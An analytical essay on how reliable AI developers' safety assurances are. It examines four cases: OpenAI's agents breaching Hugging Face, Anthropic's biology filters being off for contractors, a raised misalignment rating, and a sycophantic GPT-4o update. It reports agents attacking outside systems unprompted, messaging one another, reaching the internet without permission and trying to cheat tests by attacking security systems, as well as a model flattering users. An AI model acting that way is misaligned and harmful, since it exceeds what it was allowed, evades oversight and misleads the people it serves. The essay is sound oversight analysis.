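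Several AI safety experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached Critical. Calvin, of Encode, said "it looks awfully like this internally deployed model met the critical criteria", and Johnston, of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework led to the same conclusion. Their case is strongest on the second condition, because the models had worked for days without human direction and got into another company's systems, though nobody had told them to attack it.

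The best reply is that GPT-5.6 did little of this. OpenAI reports that a research model of comparable scale, which it never meant to release, was mainly responsible. Agents running on Sol repeated one of the exploits and copied some private test data. Since the July sentence covered only Sol, Terra and Luna, it could be true even if the research model was Critical. But OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI therefore also needed to know the research model's level, which readers could not learn from the GPT-5.6 card.

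The definition's wording is also open to dispute, as Johnston acknowledged. "All severity levels" might require a more serious flaw than those the models used, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system. A few companies' systems may not count as "many". Hugging Face may not have been a hardened target, because the agents got in partly with credentials that users had left exposed online. If it was only "reasonably hardened", the attack fits the High rating that OpenAI had already given GPT-5.6. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that cyber benchmarks and expert assessments had led the research group Epoch AI to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack.

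"A model" could also mean either one copy or many. In July, hundreds of agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, and OpenAI says this could amplify their abilities "well beyond" what any one of them could do alone. An attacker could also run hundreds of copies, so the group's ability seems the better measure of danger.

OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation, and it believes the protections on its public products would have prevented the attack. That supports the claim that customers were using a safe enough product, but it is less relevant to the rating, because a capability threshold concerns what a model can do without those protections.

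OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical. On 7 August it repeated that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, without explaining how the events of July fitted the definition. OpenAI gave no rating for the research model in its account of 26 August. On 1 September it called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical, which implies that it had not rated the research model Critical. That statement doesn't show whether OpenAI had ever tested the research model against the threshold.

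The Astra announcement gives outsiders an example of what OpenAI means by Critical. In expert-led tests, Astra built a complete attack that broke out of a hardened browser, and another that took full control of a hardened operating system. Sol had failed to complete an attack on the browsers in VulnLMP, so its rating fits OpenAI's use of the term. The July assurance was therefore probably true of GPT-5.6, but it misled anyone who took it as a limit on what OpenAI's models could do at the time.

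The same paragraph of the card contains a second reassurance that now looks weaker. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 went beyond its users' intent more often than GPT-5.5 in coding tasks, but that the rates were low. After the attack, OpenAI built a test in which models faced the hardest hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs. The two findings are compatible because the later test removed the production safeguards and asked for exploits. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce the tendency more than a hundredfold. But the low rates in the card were for ordinary coding, and the attack happened under very different conditions.

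Some people at OpenAI had seen warning signs before the card came out. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was leaving messages for others and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related incident in early July did not see the significance of the messages. The people who approved the card may not have known either, so its assurance could have been sincere and still left out something that others in the company knew.

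OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot" and wrote that it should never have happened. The company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment, which would address the part of the problem that a release document could not.

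### Eleven months without biology filters

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon as very low. One of the main protections was a set of classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. On 14 August, in its second risk report, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months these classifiers had not covered the platforms where contractors test and rate its models.

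The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access through these platforms from May 2025 to April 2026 and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the records of what the classifiers flagged. With those records, someone might have noticed much sooner that dangerous requests were getting through.

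Outside vendors hired and vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even people with basic scientific training who wanted to make a known weapon. Yet when describing its safeguards around May 2025, Anthropic had written that it allowed some users to work without the classifiers, and added, "We manually vet these users." That may have been true of the customers Anthropic had in mind, but it was not true of everyone who could use the models without classifiers.

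Anthropic then searched for misuse by having Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message that people had sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which contractors tried to draw out harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

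The search is fairly good evidence that contractors did not misuse the models on a large scale, but it could easily have missed a few cases. Anthropic noted that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got hired by a vendor, for example to do this kind of adversarial testing. Their requests would have looked like part of the job. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 that the model had flagged in these exercises, and four of those were real attempts at misuse, the sample would have missed all four about 72% of the time. Reading all 378 would have taken more work, but far less than processing 133 million exchanges.

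Anthropic came closer to calling its own assurance wrong in this case than any developer did in the other three. It wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it now rates the risk in February as low instead of very low. No known attack prompted the correction, and outsiders learned of the gap from Anthropic's own report. However, Anthropic closed the gap in April and didn't disclose it until August, so anyone who read the February report during those four months would still have found the old rating.

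In April, Anthropic learned from an outside tip about a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models for work they had not been assigned. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. After finding the eleven-month gap, the company wrote that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This is a good reason to be less confident in its other claims that its safeguards are sufficient, including claims about routes that nobody has checked.

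### From "very low" to "low" on misalignment

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, dated 28 October, that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic again rated this misalignment risk "very low" in February 2026, but raised the rating to "low" in August, citing uncertainty created by recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Two of the August report's four ratings rose, this one and the one for known weapons, but neither went above "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

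Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the argument behind the August rating. Anthropic divides the risk into misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each, the expected harm is

probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

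Because of the last factor, the rating could rise without any change in the models. For example, if Anthropic lowered its estimate of how much of some kind of harm it would catch and stop from 95% to 80%, the share left unprevented would rise from 5% to 20%, quadrupling the estimated risk.

Anthropic had good reason to doubt its ability to catch misbehaviour. It found its models' first three break-ins only when it searched old test runs after the attack by OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz asks whether a company that missed those would notice worse behaviour. Rep. Casar's office raised a similar concern in a follow-up letter. It asked again whether anyone had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, because Anthropic's first response had not addressed the question. The fourth break-in, found later, dated from January, so Anthropic chose "very low" in February without knowing that one of its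 models had already broken into an outside system.

Outsiders should treat the change mainly as a loss of confidence, because it doesn't make the earlier rating false. A catastrophe can be very unlikely even if the company's monitoring is worse than it thought, and the August report covered stronger models than the February one. Anthropic said that its February rating for known weapons had been wrong, but it did not say this about its rating for misalignment.

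The decision to raise the rating was also close. Anthropic had given an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it to check the draft for omissions and misleading statements. In its review, which Anthropic published, the model described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. If senior staff with the same evidence disagreed, the difference between "low" and "very low" deserves little weight.

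The review was favourable overall, but it criticised one part of the report as "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data, which makes good results on them less reassuring. The review also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. A review by one Claude model of claims about others is hardly independent, as the review acknowledged, so Anthropic's agreement with the criticisms is better evidence than the review alone.

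### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI published no separate system card for the update, but described in the release notes subtle changes that would make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. The assurance that OpenAI had tested the update and considered it fit for hundreds of millions of people was mostly implicit.

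OpenAI later explained that the update had done well in automated tests, and that the small group of users who tried it in a comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the release process included no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results.

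Users noticed the problem within days and shared examples of the model praising bad ideas. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also reinforced people's anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It wrote that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery. It called the launch decision a mistake and promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block future releases even when the metrics were good.

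OpenAI's test results may have been accurate, but the user comparison was a bad test for excessive flattery, because people often like being flattered. Suppose 60% of sound updates and 80% of flattering ones would do well in such a comparison. A good result should then raise a reader's estimate of the chance that an update is too flattering, for example from 10% to about 13%. The doubts of a few testers were probably better evidence of this fault than the user comparison.

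### Why the assurances failed

The four cases had different causes, and more testing of the model would have directly prevented only one of them.

| Assurance | Main cause | What might have exposed the problem sooner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 is below Critical | Wrong scope and loose wording: the card did not cover a comparable research model, and people could read "Critical" in several ways | A published rating for every model that can use tools in internal tests |
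| Known weapons risk is very low | False assumption about safeguards: that the classifiers covered everyone who needed them | Harmless trial requests sent through every route to the models |
| Misalignment risk is very low | False assumption about monitoring: that serious misbehaviour would not go unnoticed | A search of past test runs before choosing the rating |
| The GPT-4o update is fit for release | Weak test: users' approval can reward the fault | A test for flattery, and more weight on the testers' doubts |

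The contractor gap shows why the cause matters. Even if Anthropic had doubled the number of biology questions in its tests or made its classifiers twice as accurate, 133 million exchanges would still have bypassed the classifiers. Checking for the gap with a trial request on each platform would have taken little effort. When a developer writes that its safeguards are sufficient, outsiders should look for a list of where they run, because a percentage of blocked requests applies only to traffic that passes through them.

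Scope is harder for outsiders to check, since they may not know that an internal model exists. As one step to address this, OpenAI now monitors its models' written reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitors were not running on the July evaluations. When OpenAI tested its current system on records of the incident, it found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

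Meta's 2024 conclusion about hacking and Anthropic's February rating for automated research, which METR found poorly supported, may both have been right, so they don't belong on a list of reversals.

### From known reversals to an error rate

It is tempting to divide the number of known reversals by the number of assurances and treat the answer as an error rate. That would be correct only if every mistaken assurance eventually came to light. Otherwise, a rough estimate is

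error rate = known reversals ÷ (share of errors detected × number of assurances)

Suppose developers have published 20 assurances and outsiders know that 2 were reversed. If half of all wrong assurances are discovered, probably about 4 of the 20 were wrong, so the estimated error rate is 20% rather than 10%.

| Share of errors that come to light | Estimated errors among 20 assurances | Estimated error rate |
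|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 10% |
| Half | 4 | 20% |
| A third | 6 | 30% |
| One in five | 10 | 50% |

Even if the detection rate were known, two cases would be too few to estimate the error rate precisely. If each error had a 50% chance of becoming known, ten errors would produce two or fewer known reversals about 5% of the time. So the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

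Nobody knows what share of false assurances is detected. The closest public figure is California's allegation, reported by Xinhua, that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of its losses of control during testing. A developer can have many such losses without publishing a false assurance, but the figure suggests how incomplete the public record could be.

Whether an error comes to light also depends heavily on what the assurance is about. Millions of people could see GPT-4o's flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The gap in Anthropic's biology safeguards lasted eleven months, and outsiders could not see it. Suppose 10 of the 20 assurances concern visible behaviour, where 90% of errors come to light, and 10 concern hidden dangers, where 20% do. With one known reversal in each group, the estimated error rate is 11% for visible behaviour and 50% for hidden dangers.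 A developer's good record on claims that users can check is therefore weak evidence about its claims on weapons.

The number of reversals depends on what counts as one. By a strict count, there is only one in the four cases, the February verdict on known weapons, which the developer itself later called wrong. A looser count would add the GPT-4o release, the change in the misalignment rating and perhaps the disputed rating of GPT-5.6. The cases are also not a random sample. They are well known because they involve two prominent companies that publish a lot, and a developer that publishes no safety verdicts can't have one reversed.

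Developers can hide other reversals by revising their thresholds. In the August report, according to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that its models may give dangerous groups significant help but do not meet its revised threshold for novel weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" such groups, so the models might have crossed it. Mowshowitz expects leading developers to adjust a threshold when a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to be cautious about a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below it. He therefore takes their policies seriously but no longer literally. If he is right, counting broken thresholds will miss some of the most important changes of judgement.

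### Corrections and false alarms

A developer that corrects itself adds to its own list of known errors. Suppose two companies each give 20 assurances. One gets 3 wrong and reports them all, while the other gets 6 wrong and outsiders discover only one. The first company looks three times as bad, although it made half as many mistakes. Outsiders who simply counted reversals would reward the second company for keeping quiet.

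Self-correction should therefore count in a developer's favour when outsiders judge its honesty. Anthropic could have left the February rating alone, since no outsider seems to have known about the contractor gap. Mowshowitz was initially sceptical of the risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic had disclosed alarming things it did not have to. He added the condition that it was not silently leaving out the worst. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, but this may only mean that no rival had looked as hard or reported what it found. These disclosures do not make the original rating more accurate, so a reader can reasonably have less confidence in Anthropic's next "very low" rating even while trusting the company more to admit its mistakes.

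Developers can also err in the other direction. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High in biology as a precaution, and wrote that laboratory studies with people "may ultimately change this conclusion". It also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence. Either rating may have overstated the danger. But OpenAI's warning in August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra held up after three more weeks of testing.

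Safeguards can also be too strict. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company first released Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier, which also restricted harmless work, because waiting for a better one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. After consulting internal and external experts, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more benign uses. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a change corrects excessive caution or gives in to customers. The most useful evidence would be results showing that the narrower classifier still blocked as many dangerous requests as the original.

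False alarms rarely become public reversals, because no attack or scandal reveals that a model was less dangerous than its developer feared, but they are a normal result of being strict. In the earlier example with 1,000 models, the strict developer withheld its assurance from 90 safe models and 80 unsafe ones, so 53% of its refusals were false alarms. The lax developer withheld its assurance from 9 safe models and 20 unsafe ones, so 31% of its refusals were false alarms. The strict developer raised more false alarms, but its assurances were also more reliable. If OpenAI's laboratory studies eventually show that GPT-5.6 did not deserve its High rating in biology, OpenAI will have misjudged the model, but that mistake would be weak evidence that its assurances are reliable.
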